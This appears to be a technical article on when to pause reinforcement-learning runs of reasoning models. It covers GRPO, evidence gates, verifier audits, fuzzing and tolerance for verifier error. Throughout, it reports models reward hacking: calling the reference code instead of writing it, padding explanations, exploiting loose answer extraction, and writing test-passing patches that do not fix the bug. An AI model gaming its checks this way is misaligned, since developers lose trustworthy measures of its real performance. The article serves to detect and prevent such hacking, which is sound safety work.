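# When to pause reinforcement learning of reasoning models: checks, warning signs and stopping rules

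## Reward and quality in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers apply it to large language models after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, the usual form is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model being trained, called the policy, samples answers to tasks such as math problems or programming exercises. A verifier, usually a program but sometimes a second model, determines which answers earn a reward. Each sampled attempt at a task, including its reasoning and any tool use, is called a rollout.

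RLVR can produce very large gains. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, without first giving the model worked solutions to imitate. At every step, however, the training software produces the training reward rather than competition accuracy. The training reward is the average score the verifier gives to rollouts on training tasks, and it can keep climbing while the model gets worse at what its developers wanted.

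### One training step

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One step runs as follows.

1. **Sample.** The software draws a batch of tasks, and the policy makes several attempts at each. R1-Zero's steps covered 32 questions with 16 rollouts apiece, 512 in all.
2. **Score.** The verifier gives each rollout a number. For math, DeepSeek's rules compared the final answer with a known one; for code, they ran the program against test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, went to rollouts that put their reasoning inside the required tags.
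3. **Compare.** The software turns each score into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse a rollout did than the other attempts at the same task.
4. **Update.** The software changes the model's weights so that the tokens (word fragments) of above-average rollouts become more likely and those of below-average rollouts less likely. Then the new policy samples the next batch.

Clipping and a drift penalty limit the update. For clipping, the software divides each token's new probability by its probability at the time of sampling. Once that ratio leaves a set range, moving it further out no longer improves the training objective. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about small-budget runs, puts the usual range at about 20% either way. The ​drift penalty discourages the model from moving away from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek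 replaced that copy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without tying the policy to its starting point.

Step 4 feeds into step 1, so if a shortcut earns reward in one batch, the policy will probably use it more often in the next. This loop can repeat thousands of times, as in R1-Zero's training, which ran for 10,400 steps.

### The advantage formula

GRPO computes the advantage from the group of rollouts for a single task:

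A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here r is the reward of one rollout. The group mean is the average reward over all rollouts for the same task, and the group standard deviation measures how widely those rewards spread. A is the advantage, which in the basic version is the same for every token in the rollout. Older methods trained a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group mean instead.

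In an example from Verma, four attempts at a math question score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all four score the same, each score equals the mean and the group provides no learning signal. The standard deviation is then zero, so GRPO code usually adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *OR Else* (2026) includes this constant in its formula.

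Dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages for questions with nearly all right or nearly all wrong answers, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among GRPO's biases. If the verifier accepts one rollout out of 16, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the success gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26. If the verifier accepts eight of the 16, each success gets only +1.

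Normalizing rewards within a group strongly reinforces a rare success, which is fine if the success is legitimate. But *Kevin* (2025), which describes training models to write fast GPU code, reports a case where the model cheated. A 7-billion-parameter model often failed to write a working program, and some of its rollouts called the reference implementation they were supposed to replace. Those were probably the only rollouts in their groups to earn any reward, so normalization reinforced them disproportionately. Moving to a stronger base model helped, though that model also found shortcuts.

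Response length can also distort the update. The objective in *DeepSeekMath* divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, corrects a bias toward longer responses. An increase in response length during training is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning.

### What the training reward measures

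GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward before updating the model, so the average reward on the dashboard doesn't determine the updates. That average covers only the training tasks and counts only what the verifier accepts.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish the true objective, which is what the developers want, from the proxy reward that training actually maximizes. The two tend to rise together early in training, but strong optimization then pushes the policy toward unusual outputs for which the proxy is a poor guide. Wang and colleagues argue that programmatic verifiers have this problem too, since a verifier that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same score as a sound derivation. Training reward can rise because of more right answers or more false accepts (wrong answers that the verifier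 rewards), and the reward curve looks the same in both cases. Developers can measure the verifier's error rate before the run.

To learn anything more they need a held-out metric, a score on tasks that never update the model.

### Why reward can rise while held-out results fall

There are four common reasons, and they call for different repairs.

In **reward hacking**, the policy gains reward by exploiting a flaw in the verifier or the task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports a controlled test on puzzles in which a model must infer a general rule. When a loose verifier set the reward, the reward kept climbing while the score under a stricter verifier leveled off but did not drop, because the policy had found answers that passed without stating a real rule. When the strict verifier set the reward, the two scores moved together throughout, which is good evidence that the loose verifier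 caused the gap.

In other experiments, quality did drop. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used a model as the judge and deliberately trained far past the point where validation accuracy stopped improving. Accuracy then fell sharply as reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge would approve. Giving the judge the true answer for as little as 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026), a model trained in an environment with a planted loophole ended with more reward than one trained in a clean environment, but lost reasoning ability. DeepSeek saw the same pattern outside the laboratory: performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell while reward from its learned helpfulness model rose. That reward came from a model of human preferences rather than a rule-based verifier, so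 this is only indirect evidence against RLVR.

Models trained with a flawed verifier do not always learn to hack it. Most of the off-the-shelf models in *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed of number puzzles, had little initial tendency to cheat and could still benefit from training on an imperfect reward. When hacking emerged, legitimate performance got worse at the same time. Some models started cheating after their true score had stalled, and others abandoned solutions that were already correct.

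Quality can fall even when the reward does not rise. Verma describes a search agent whose reward held at 0.50 while its real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

**Overfitting to training tasks.** In this case the verifier correctly accepts the answers, but the policy has learned things that help only on the tasks it practices. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, compared ordinary GRPO with a version that, every ten steps, kept only the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix. Ordinary GRPO earned much more training reward, but the two versions differed only marginally on the test set, so much of the extra reward apparently did not carry over to new problems. This is only partial evidence of overfitting, since test accuracy did not fall. Repetition probably matters too, and its amount varies between runs: R1-Zero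 went through its questions 1.6 times, while the runs in *Countdown-Code* made five passes over 4,000 problems.

A policy can improve at the rewarded task, even on new problems, while losing abilities that the reward ignores. In a DeepSeek experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoning increasingly mixed languages as training went on, because nothing in the reward discouraged it. Adding a reward for the share of words in the target language stopped the drift but slightly lowered the model's score on a coding benchmark. A held-out test that checks only final answers in math would not have detected the language mixing or the drop in coding performance.

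Poor results sometimes come from a fault in the evaluation rather than in the model. One model looked broken when Verma evaluated it with a limit of 512 tokens, which cut off its reasoning before the answer, and a loose rule for extracting answers from the text. After he turned off the long reasoning mode, raised the limit to 2,048 tokens and tightened the extraction rule, the model scored 90.5%, compared with 89.5% before training.

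Token limits are a particular hazard in RLVR because answers often get longer during training. R1-Zero's answers did, and both their length and the model's performance jumped when DeepSeek doubled the limit on rollouts from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. An evaluation with a fixed cap could therefore show a decline caused entirely by unfinished answers. Decoding settings can also change the result. Another of Verma's models gained 16.7 points over its base when it always chose the most likely next token, but lost 23.6 points with its reasoning mode on, a real loss that the first test had hidden.

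### Numerical instability

Training can also break down for reasons unrelated to the verifier. Large runs use one program to generate rollouts quickly and another to compute updates. Both hold the same weights, but they round and add numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. As a result, the policy that wrote the answers differs slightly from the one that the update adjusts.

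*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of this mismatch by using a rollout program that matches the trainer bit for bit. With a standard rollout program, a 30-billion-parameter model improved until about step 280, after which its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its validation reward from 0.293 to 0.067. The matched run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a validation reward of 0.534.

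When a run is unstable, training reward usually falls along with the other metrics, but instability can also leave reward steady at a lower level than the run could have reached. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a run without any correction stayed near a reward of 0.74, while runs that limited the mismatch between training and inference reached about 0.86.

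A useful tool for separating these cases is a trusted re-score, a second grading of a sample of rollouts by a stronger checker that plays no part in the reward. Combined with held-out tests it gives roughly this pattern:

| Cause | Training reward | Trusted re-score of training rollouts | New tasks of the same kind | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Rises or holds | Stalls or falls | Stall or fall | Vary |
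| Overfitting | Rises | Rises | Stall or fall | Vary |
| Loss of ignored abilities | Rises | Rises | Hold or improve | Fall |
| Evaluation fault | Rises | Rises | Seem to fall until someone fixes the test | May seem to fall as well |
| Numerical instability | Usually falls | Falls | Fall | Probably fall |

Real runs can mix several of these. Entropy (how varied the policy's choices are) and other signals from inside the run can give earlier hints.

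### Evidence gates and the four actions

An evidence gate is a condition, written before the run, that measurements must meet for training to continue or for the developer to scale it up. It specifies a metric, a threshold and what happens on failure. A team that instead picks its criterion afterward can nearly always find a number that favors carrying on. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* takes the same approach in a research comparison, with rules fixed in advance that choose between methods by held-out accuracy at the final checkpoint rather than by training reward. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model to which training can return.

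Practitioners use several related terms. Stop criteria set out when to end a run. Promotion gates determine whether a checkpoint may move on to the next stage or to users. Verma's gates require, among other things, a held-out test of at least 500 samples and the same test script for the trained model and its base. A blocking threshold is a measured value beyond which the next step is not allowed. A safety case is broader. It is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Because it deals with harm, a model can pass one even as its math gets worse. Pausing after a security breach or misbehavior is likewise separate from pausing over falling quality.

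When a run fails its gate, the developer has four possible actions:

- **Pausing** halts the updates but keeps the weights and the rest of the training state, so that the run can resume from the same point.
- **Stopping** ends the run for good. An earlier checkpoint may still be worth using.
- **Returning to a checkpoint** discards the updates made since that copy. Training may then continue from there, preferably with something changed.
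- **Refusing to scale up** leaves the current run alone but withholds a larger model, more computing power or a longer schedule. DeepSeek faced this decision when it tried its method on a 30-billion-parameter model before the 660-billion-parameter one. It called the small-scale results promising and went ahead, without stating a threshold.

The right choice depends on the cause. If the evaluation is faulty, pausing to fix it is enough, and returning to an old checkpoint would discard good training. If training is unstable, it makes sense to return to a checkpoint from before the decline and fix the numerical mismatch. If the model is overfitting, it may be necessary to add new tasks or end the run. If the model is reward hacking, returning to an earlier checkpoint is not enough, because a policy that resumes training against the same verifier will probably find the same exploit again. *Reinforcement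 Learning from Meta-Evaluation* notes that stopping early based on validation accuracy avoids the damage from its own collapse but leaves the weakness in place.

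## Testing the verifier before training

A verifier audit measures how often a verifier gives the wrong verdict, before any model trains against it. The auditors feed it answers that they already know to be right or wrong and count the mistakes. This is cheap next to a training run: Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, collected 307,420 verdicts on ordinary processors, without any GPUs. The work goes in this order:

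1. Write down what the task demands.
2. Build a labeled set of right and wrong answers in many forms.
3. Measure false accepts and false rejects (right answers that the verifier refuses) for each type of answer.
4. Generate odd inputs automatically, a technique that software engineers call fuzzing.
5. Run a strict and a permissive version of the verifier on the same inputs.
6. Inspect every disagreement between them.

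### What the task demands

Checking a verifier's verdicts requires a written statement of what counts as correct. *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics, includes a checklist for human reviewers that would suit most tasks. Reviewers ask whether the instructions make the output format clear, whether the verifier checks every essential constraint, and whether it rejects answers that look plausible but are incomplete. They also ask whether it accepts any valid answer or only the stored one. These questions are about verifier coverage, which is how many of the task's requirements and valid ways to answer the verifier judges correctly.

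For an agent that uses tools, the specification must also cover what should not happen. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) uses two terms from work on program specification. The postcondition is what a run must change, and the frame condition is what it must leave alone. If a user asks an agent to send three payment requests, the frame condition rules out a fourth.

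The stored answers need checking too, since even a perfect comparison with a wrong answer produces a wrong reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises.

### Building the labeled set

The most realistic test cases for a verifier are answers that models wrote. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, took 1,000 questions from each of four math training sets, collected two sets of answers, and had GPT-4o label all 8,000 examples. They compared 1,000 of the labels with human judgments and found close agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

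Xin avoided the need for a labeler by altering known answers. Turning a fraction into a decimal, for instance, gives another right answer, while adding one to a number gives a wrong one. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 answers. The labels are certain, but real models don't produce these variants in the same proportions, so the measured error rates don't predict the error rates in a training run.

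For code, a second, larger set of tests can supply provisional labels. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) sampled 16 solutions per task from an untrained model for MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Each exercise has about three tests in the original version and about 105 in an extended version. Zhang flagged solutions that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones.

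Some labeled answers should stay out of the verifier's development, because a verifier will nearly always do well on the cases its developers used to tune it. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), which has agents rebuild scientific software from examples of its output, used 35,873 constructed cases to set the verifier's numerical tolerances. It then froze the verifier and compared it with a blinded human review of 200 further cases. The verifier accepted 2 of 100 invalid outputs and rejected 2 of 100 valid ones.

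### Error rates by type of answer

The two rates have different denominators:

false accept rate = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

false reject rate = right answers rejected / all right answers

Published false-accept rates don't always use the number of wrong answers as the denominator. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares two verifiers on 500 math answers. A rule-based checker made 52 false rejects and no false accepts, while a model used as a judge made 81 false rejects and 168 false accepts. The paper divides by all 500 answers, which gives the judge a false-accept rate of 33.6%. But the judge's 81 false rejects were right answers, so at most 419 answers were wrong, and the judge accepted at least 40% of the wrong ones.

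Rule-based math checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In Huang and colleagues' tests, more than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected about 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on a harder dataset. They rejected a larger share of correct answers when the answers came from stronger models. An audit that uses only a weak model's answers may therefore overestimate the verifier's accuracy later in training.

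Sorting errors by type shows what to repair. Xin tested four math verifiers on rewritten answers that were all correct, and the verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Two settings of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. Under the library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, so a correct answer could lose its reward because of a trailing period. *TinyV* (2025) instead identifies ordinary words in the answer or the reference as the main cause of false rejects. The two findings are compatible because Xin's proportions depend on which rewrites went into the test. To decide which fault to fix first, a developer should look at answers from the model about to be trained.

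Test results should list crashes separately from rejections. One of Xin's verifiers returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the correct answers, but every verdict it returned was right. Others judged every answer but wrongly rejected some correct ones. Either fault can leave a correct rollout without its reward, but the first calls for better parsing and the second for better comparison. Counting crashes as rejections also hides false accepts, because a verifier that crashes on every wrong answer would appear to reject them all.

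Judges should be tested on hostile inputs as well as ordinary ones. In tests cited by Gupta and Joshi, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model approved an average of 80.6% of responses with no real content, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, while GPT-4o approved 14.6%. Accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't show that a judge will resist such inputs. Huang and colleagues found that some judges trained specifically for verification were more accurate on labeled answers than general-purpose models, but easier to hack once reinforcement learning began.

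### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose a verifier accepts none of n wrong answers. If its real false accept rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the verifier accepts none of 300 wrong answers, the bound is 0.99%. A few false accepts raise it quickly. By the same kind of calculation, the 2 false accepts in 100 from the terminal-task review are consistent with a real rate as high as 6.2%.

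Even a 1% false-accept rate can let through many wrong answers in a long training run. R1-Zero's training produced about 5.3 million rollouts. If half had been wrong and the verifier had accepted 1% of those, about 27,000 wrong answers would have earned reward. The effect of these errors on the model depends heavily on whether it can learn to reproduce them.

The formula also assumes that wrong answers are independent, which is often false when one program generates many variants of the same question. *VeRA* (2026), a system for generating math problems, had no errors in an expert audit of 209 items, which gives a bound of 1.4%. But the items came from only 149 families, and the items in each family shared an answer program. Counting each family once raises the bound to 2.0%.

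The choice of wrong answers in the sample matters even more. One of Xin's verifiers compared numbers with a tolerance proportional to their size. It rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers below 10,000 but accepted all 206 at 10,000 and above. An auditor who tested only the smaller numbers would have concluded that the false accept rate was below 0.3% and missed the fault.

It makes sense to set the sample size separately for each type of wrong answer. Three hundred answers spread evenly over ten types leave 30 for each. Even if the verifier rejects all 30, the upper bound on its error rate for that type is 9.5%. Lowering the bound to 1% for every type takes about 3,000 answers in total.

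A sample taken before training is also a poor guide to how well the verifier will judge answers that the policy learns to write later. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with a verifier that had no stored answer to compare against. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger. The experiment did not involve reinforcement learning, but its result is a good reason to keep re-scoring rollouts during the run.

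### Fuzzing

A hand-built set contains the mistakes its builders thought of. Fuzzing extends it by applying many small changes to known answers and running the verifier on the results. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tried this on verifiers for math answers, tool calls written in JSON (a structured text format), and short Python programs. For each, Ray wrote a faulty version with common programming mistakes and a strict version without them, then ran both on the same generated answers and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

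The planted faults fall into a few classes:

- **Loose extraction** takes the answer from the wrong part of the response, or ignores a contradiction between two answers.
- **Loose comparison** accepts a nearby number as equal to the right one.
- **Incomplete checking** looks at the structure of a tool call but not its values, or runs only the tests that the model can see.
- **Wrong evidence** treats text that a program prints as proof that the program works.

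The faulty verifiers accepted 83% of wrong math answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs. Ray then added checks one at a time, which shows how much each of them helped:

| Task | Wrong answers per seed | Accepted at first | Check with the largest effect | Accepted after all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 120 | 100 | Require a marked final answer (100 → 28) | 0 |
| JSON tool calls | 500 | 437 | Check the argument values (374 → 187) | 0 |
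| Code | 100 | 55 | Require returned values, not printed text (55 → 26) | 0 |

These effects depend on the order in which the checks run. In math, rejecting contradictory answers seemed to have no effect, but that check ran after the rule about marked answers, which may already have removed the same cases.

Ray also tested how easily a search process could find the faults using only the reward. The search drew from a fixed pool of answer templates and found a false accept within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials for math and 98 of 100 for tool calls. A simple learning algorithm trained on the faulty math verifier ended with an average reward of 0.97, but the strict verifier accepted only 17% of its answers.

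The high acceptance rates can't be generalized to verifiers in real use, because Ray planted the faults. The zeros are not very surprising, since the strict versions contained checks for those faults. The main generated sets for tool calls and code contained no correct answers, so they could not show whether the strict versions would reject correct answers. Ray also did not train a language model. The study is best read as a demonstration of the method and as decent evidence that an optimizer can easily find faults of this kind.

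### Strict and permissive versions

Ray's test of existing software shows why a low false accept rate isn't enough. The open-source math checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray's specification counted as wrong. All ten mentioned the right value without presenting it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was a mistake depends on the specification. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could parse only 76% of all the inputs, compared with 90% for math-verify. A third tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 bad tool calls because it failed to parse any of them, which Ray rightly counts as a failure.

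When two versions of a verifier disagree, the stricter one can be wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded solutions in one training experiment that had passed the original MBPP tests but failed the extra ones. About 48% were definitely wrong code, so counting every disagreement as a false accept would have roughly doubled the number of false accepts.

The comparison was still useful before training because Zhang's check of 16 samples per task predicted quite well which tasks would later reward solutions that failed the extra tests. The rank correlation was 0.80, where 1 would mean an identical order. The check did not predict how much harm the trained model would show, which was very little in this experiment.

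For larger software tasks, running the code can settle many disagreements. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) studied 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports with tests for the fix. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug. It produced passing patches for 14 tasks, but for three of these, the only passing patches were the real fix. For the other 11, or 22.4% of the 49 tasks, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix when Rajan ran both on the same inputs. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, the figure rose to 57.8%. The rate depends on both the tests and the attacker, so an audit with a weak attacker can make the tests look more reliable than they are.

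A patch that behaves differently from the reference fix isn't always wrong. Rajan also checked 873 patches from the training data of an open coding agent, all of which had passed their tests. Of these, 169 behaved differently from the reference fix on a case that the bug report described. A reviewing model classified 60 of the 169 as wrong, 91 as harmless and 18 as unclear. Fifteen of the harmless patches followed the bug report more closely than the reference did, which is a fault in the task rather than in the patch.

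Repairs to the verifier need testing too. When a model wrote new tests to block the bad patches, 61.9% of the tests also failed on the reference fix, so Rajan discarded any test that the reference fix could not pass. A model then judged whether the remaining tests blocked the bad patches. Running the code could check 42 of the cases where it said they did, and the model was wrong in 16 of them. It is safer to run each new test on both patches and keep it only if the reference fix passes and the bad patch fails.

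### Side effects in tool-using tasks

Most of these methods are meant to find runs that pass without doing the task, but Abrich looked for runs that do the task and also change something nobody asked for. The study covers AppWorld, where agents operate simulated everyday apps, and WorkArena, where they fill in forms and place orders in ServiceNow, a business system. Researchers also use both benchmarks for reinforcement learning.

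Abrich edited correct runs by hand to omit or alter requested work, or to add an unrequested change. Abrich then executed each edited run through the benchmark's normal actions. Before the verifier graded the run, a separate program inspected the stored data to find out what had changed. A pass counted as a false accept only if that inspection confirmed the unwanted effect.

The AppWorld audit covered 48 tasks, three variants of each of 16 templates. Abrich repeated the last write (an action that changes stored data) in every correct run, and 39 of the edited runs passed. In 33, the repeat added no further write to the database, so Abrich did not count them as false accepts. The other six created real duplicates, such as an extra payment request, and came from all three variants of two templates whose tests never counted the new records. Adding one count check per template made the tests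 reject all six duplicates and still pass the six correct runs.

WorkArena checks for unrequested changes to a form, but the evidence is stored in the web page, and submitting the form usually erases it. When the verifier ran once after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs in which an extra field was filled in. Running it after every field entry caught 16 of 24 such runs. Abrich then stored the evidence outside the page, and the repaired verifier rejected all 12 edited runs in the test and accepted all 12 correct ones.

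The controls revealed no loophole. Of 261 runs with missing or wrong work, the two sets of verifiers rejected 252, and the nine they accepted were harmless because the omitted field already had the right value by default. The verifiers also rejected all 118 runs that completed a nearly identical task, such as one with a different amount or recipient. So they were good at checking the postcondition but unreliable on the frame condition, at least for the edits that Abrich tried. He wrote those edits after reading the verifiers' code, so the contrast partly reflects where he looked for weaknesses.

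We can't tell from these counts how common such loopholes are. The six duplicates came from two templates, so they are closer to two findings than to six. In WorkArena, 48 of the 84 planned comparisons produced no usable result. Abrich also has a commercial interest in the subject, as the founder of a company whose software includes tools for checking what automated actions did.

Abrich trained no model, so did not test whether training would find these loopholes. Three published training methods compute their rewards from AppWorld's tests and use a task set that includes the payment template, so they would give a run with a duplicate request the same full reward as a correct run. That would neither encourage nor discourage duplicates. Agents sometimes repeat the call without prompting. Among 249 earlier benchmark runs that created a payment request, 29 issued the same one twice. All 29 failed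 their tasks, so none of them shows an undeserved pass.

### The seven-verifier gap audit

An audit is more useful if it predicts what training will do. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested this in a setting where they could compute the true reward exactly. An access-control program allows or blocks an agent's tool call based on ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data. The model must explain the decision, and the true reward measures whether the explanation cites the features that determined the decision. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so a program can work out every correct reason.

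The researchers then damaged the verifier in seven ways:

- **Outcome-only** checks whether the explanation states the right decision and ignores the reasons.
- **Sufficiency** rewards citing enough features to settle the decision, with no penalty for irrelevant extras.
- **Recall-only** rewards citing the relevant features, again with no penalty for extras.
- **Extraction noise** randomly flips whether each feature counts as cited.
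- **Coarse taxonomy** treats related features as interchangeable.
- **Stale policy** uses an access-control program with one rule missing.
- **Model judge** has a language model identify the cited features.

The audit did not require training a model. The researchers wrote six kinds of explanations for 60 situations, from accurate ones to ones that padded the answer with every feature, and scored them with both the true and the damaged verifier. They then computed the selection error and the signed gap. Selection error is the probability that the damaged verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half, so random choice would give 0.5. The signed gap is the damaged verifier's average score minus the true verifier's, so it is positive for an optimistic verifier and negative for a pessimistic one.

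They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each verifier. The model started with a true score of 0.731, and training on the exact reward raised this to 0.871 on average. Where the table gives two final scores, each comes from a different random seed.

| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | Final true score | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | Learning signal vanished |
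| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | Hacked by padding |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | Hacked by padding |
| Extraction noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 | Weaker learning |
| Extraction noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | Weaker learning |
| Extraction noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 | Weaker learning |
| Stale policy | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 | Little or no harm |
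| Coarse taxonomy | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 | Little harm |
| Model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | Little or no harm |

The two numbers sort the runs fairly well. Runs with a large selection error and a positive gap showed hacking, those with a large error and a negative gap showed weak learning, and those with a small error mostly showed little harm. Outcome-only also required measuring how much reward varied between rollouts. Nearly every rollout stated the right decision and got full reward, so 137 of the 150 steps had no reward differences to learn from. A short pilot run can reveal this in advance. The judge was a good test of the audit because the researchers had informally expected the model to hack the judge. The audit pointed to little harm, and the researchers observed little.

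They also fitted a formula for the damage, meaning the loss in true score compared with training on the exact reward:

damage ≈ β × s × u

Here s is the selection error and u is the share of steps that produce a learning signal. The coefficient β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, and the actual damage was 0.204. For the outcome-only case, it gives about 0.07, less than half of the actual 0.158. The researchers computed the selection errors for this fit after the original runs had finished, so the close matches are not predictions.

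The paper recommends erring toward pessimism when a developer has to choose, but its results support this less strongly than the two coefficients suggest. Recall-only and 15% noise had almost the same selection error and did about the same damage, 0.18 for the first and 0.19 to 0.22 for the second. The optimistic verifier has a larger coefficient because its damage occurred in half as many useful steps, but the model ended up no worse.

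A second implementation tested the prediction on new runs. The sufficiency verifier again did damage in all ten runs, in seven of them by more than two standard errors, and the model again padded its explanations. The damage was smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs, and the coefficients fell to 0.565 and 0.175. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, including numerical precision and the number of trainable weights, but none accounted for it.

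A gap audit therefore looks useful for comparing verifiers and predicting what kind of problems to expect, but not for setting a threshold on expected damage. The evidence covers models of about 4 billion parameters and essentially one kind of task. It also relies on an exact true reward, which most developers don't have. Developers could use human labels for the test explanations instead, but Arunkumar and colleagues did not test how well the audit works when labels contain mistakes.

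## How much verifier error a run tolerates

After an audit, the developer has to decide whether the verifier's error rates are low enough to start training. No single rate is enough to decide this, because the kind of error also matters. A verifier that wrongly rejects a fifth of correct answers may do little more than slow training, but one that accepts a rare kind of wrong answer may ruin the run if the policy can learn to produce it.

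### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier's error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. A systematic error depends on something else about the question or answer, such as a keyword or format. The policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but it cannot influence random ones.

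Random errors mostly slow learning because they tend to cancel out. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this on the MBPP coding exercises. With probability p, they reversed every test result for a whole group of rollouts, and they drew again each time the task came up. A reversal flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so over many groups:

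average advantage = (1 − 2p) × clean advantage

At p = 0.2, four groups in five push the policy the right way and one pushes it the wrong way, which leaves 60% of the signal. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with this much noise scored within 1 percentage point of a clean run, and at 30% noise it scored about 2 points lower. These estimates are imprecise, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Noise that affected rollouts or single tests separately did more damage, lowering the peak score by 3.0 to 4.6 points at a rate of only 10%, though most of those figures come from one or two runs.

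Systematic false rejects often have a similar effect, because the policy can learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both improved at the task after a delay. So false rejects can produce strange behavior even when accuracy recovers. If the verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the policy can't learn that subject from the reward.

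### The tolerance condition

For random errors there is a simple condition for learning. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, express it with Youden's index, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups:

J = true accept rate − false accept rate

The true accept rate is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and J is that rate minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If a verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.5, so right answers earn 0.5 more reward than wrong ones on average. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ, so the average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is J/σ.

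If J is positive, updates favor right answers and accuracy rises. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if J is negative, accuracy falls. In the model that Rad and colleagues analyze, noise slows learning but doesn't change the final result as long as J is positive. A J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial noise, validation accuracy went from rising to falling as J dropped below zero.

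Training runs are finite, so slower learning can still produce a worse model. Gupta and Joshi report that in those experiments, models trained with a J of 0.3 scored 14.6 to 16.0, compared with 20.8 for clean training. They also cite a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4. A positive J is therefore only a minimum requirement, even when the errors are random.

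### Why it fails for systematic errors

J averages over all wrong answers, but training can shift the policy toward the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, so that J is 0.99. If the wrong answers it accepts all contain one phrase that always passes, an answer with that phrase gets the same reward as a right answer. As the policy uses the phrase more, the false accept rate rises and J falls.

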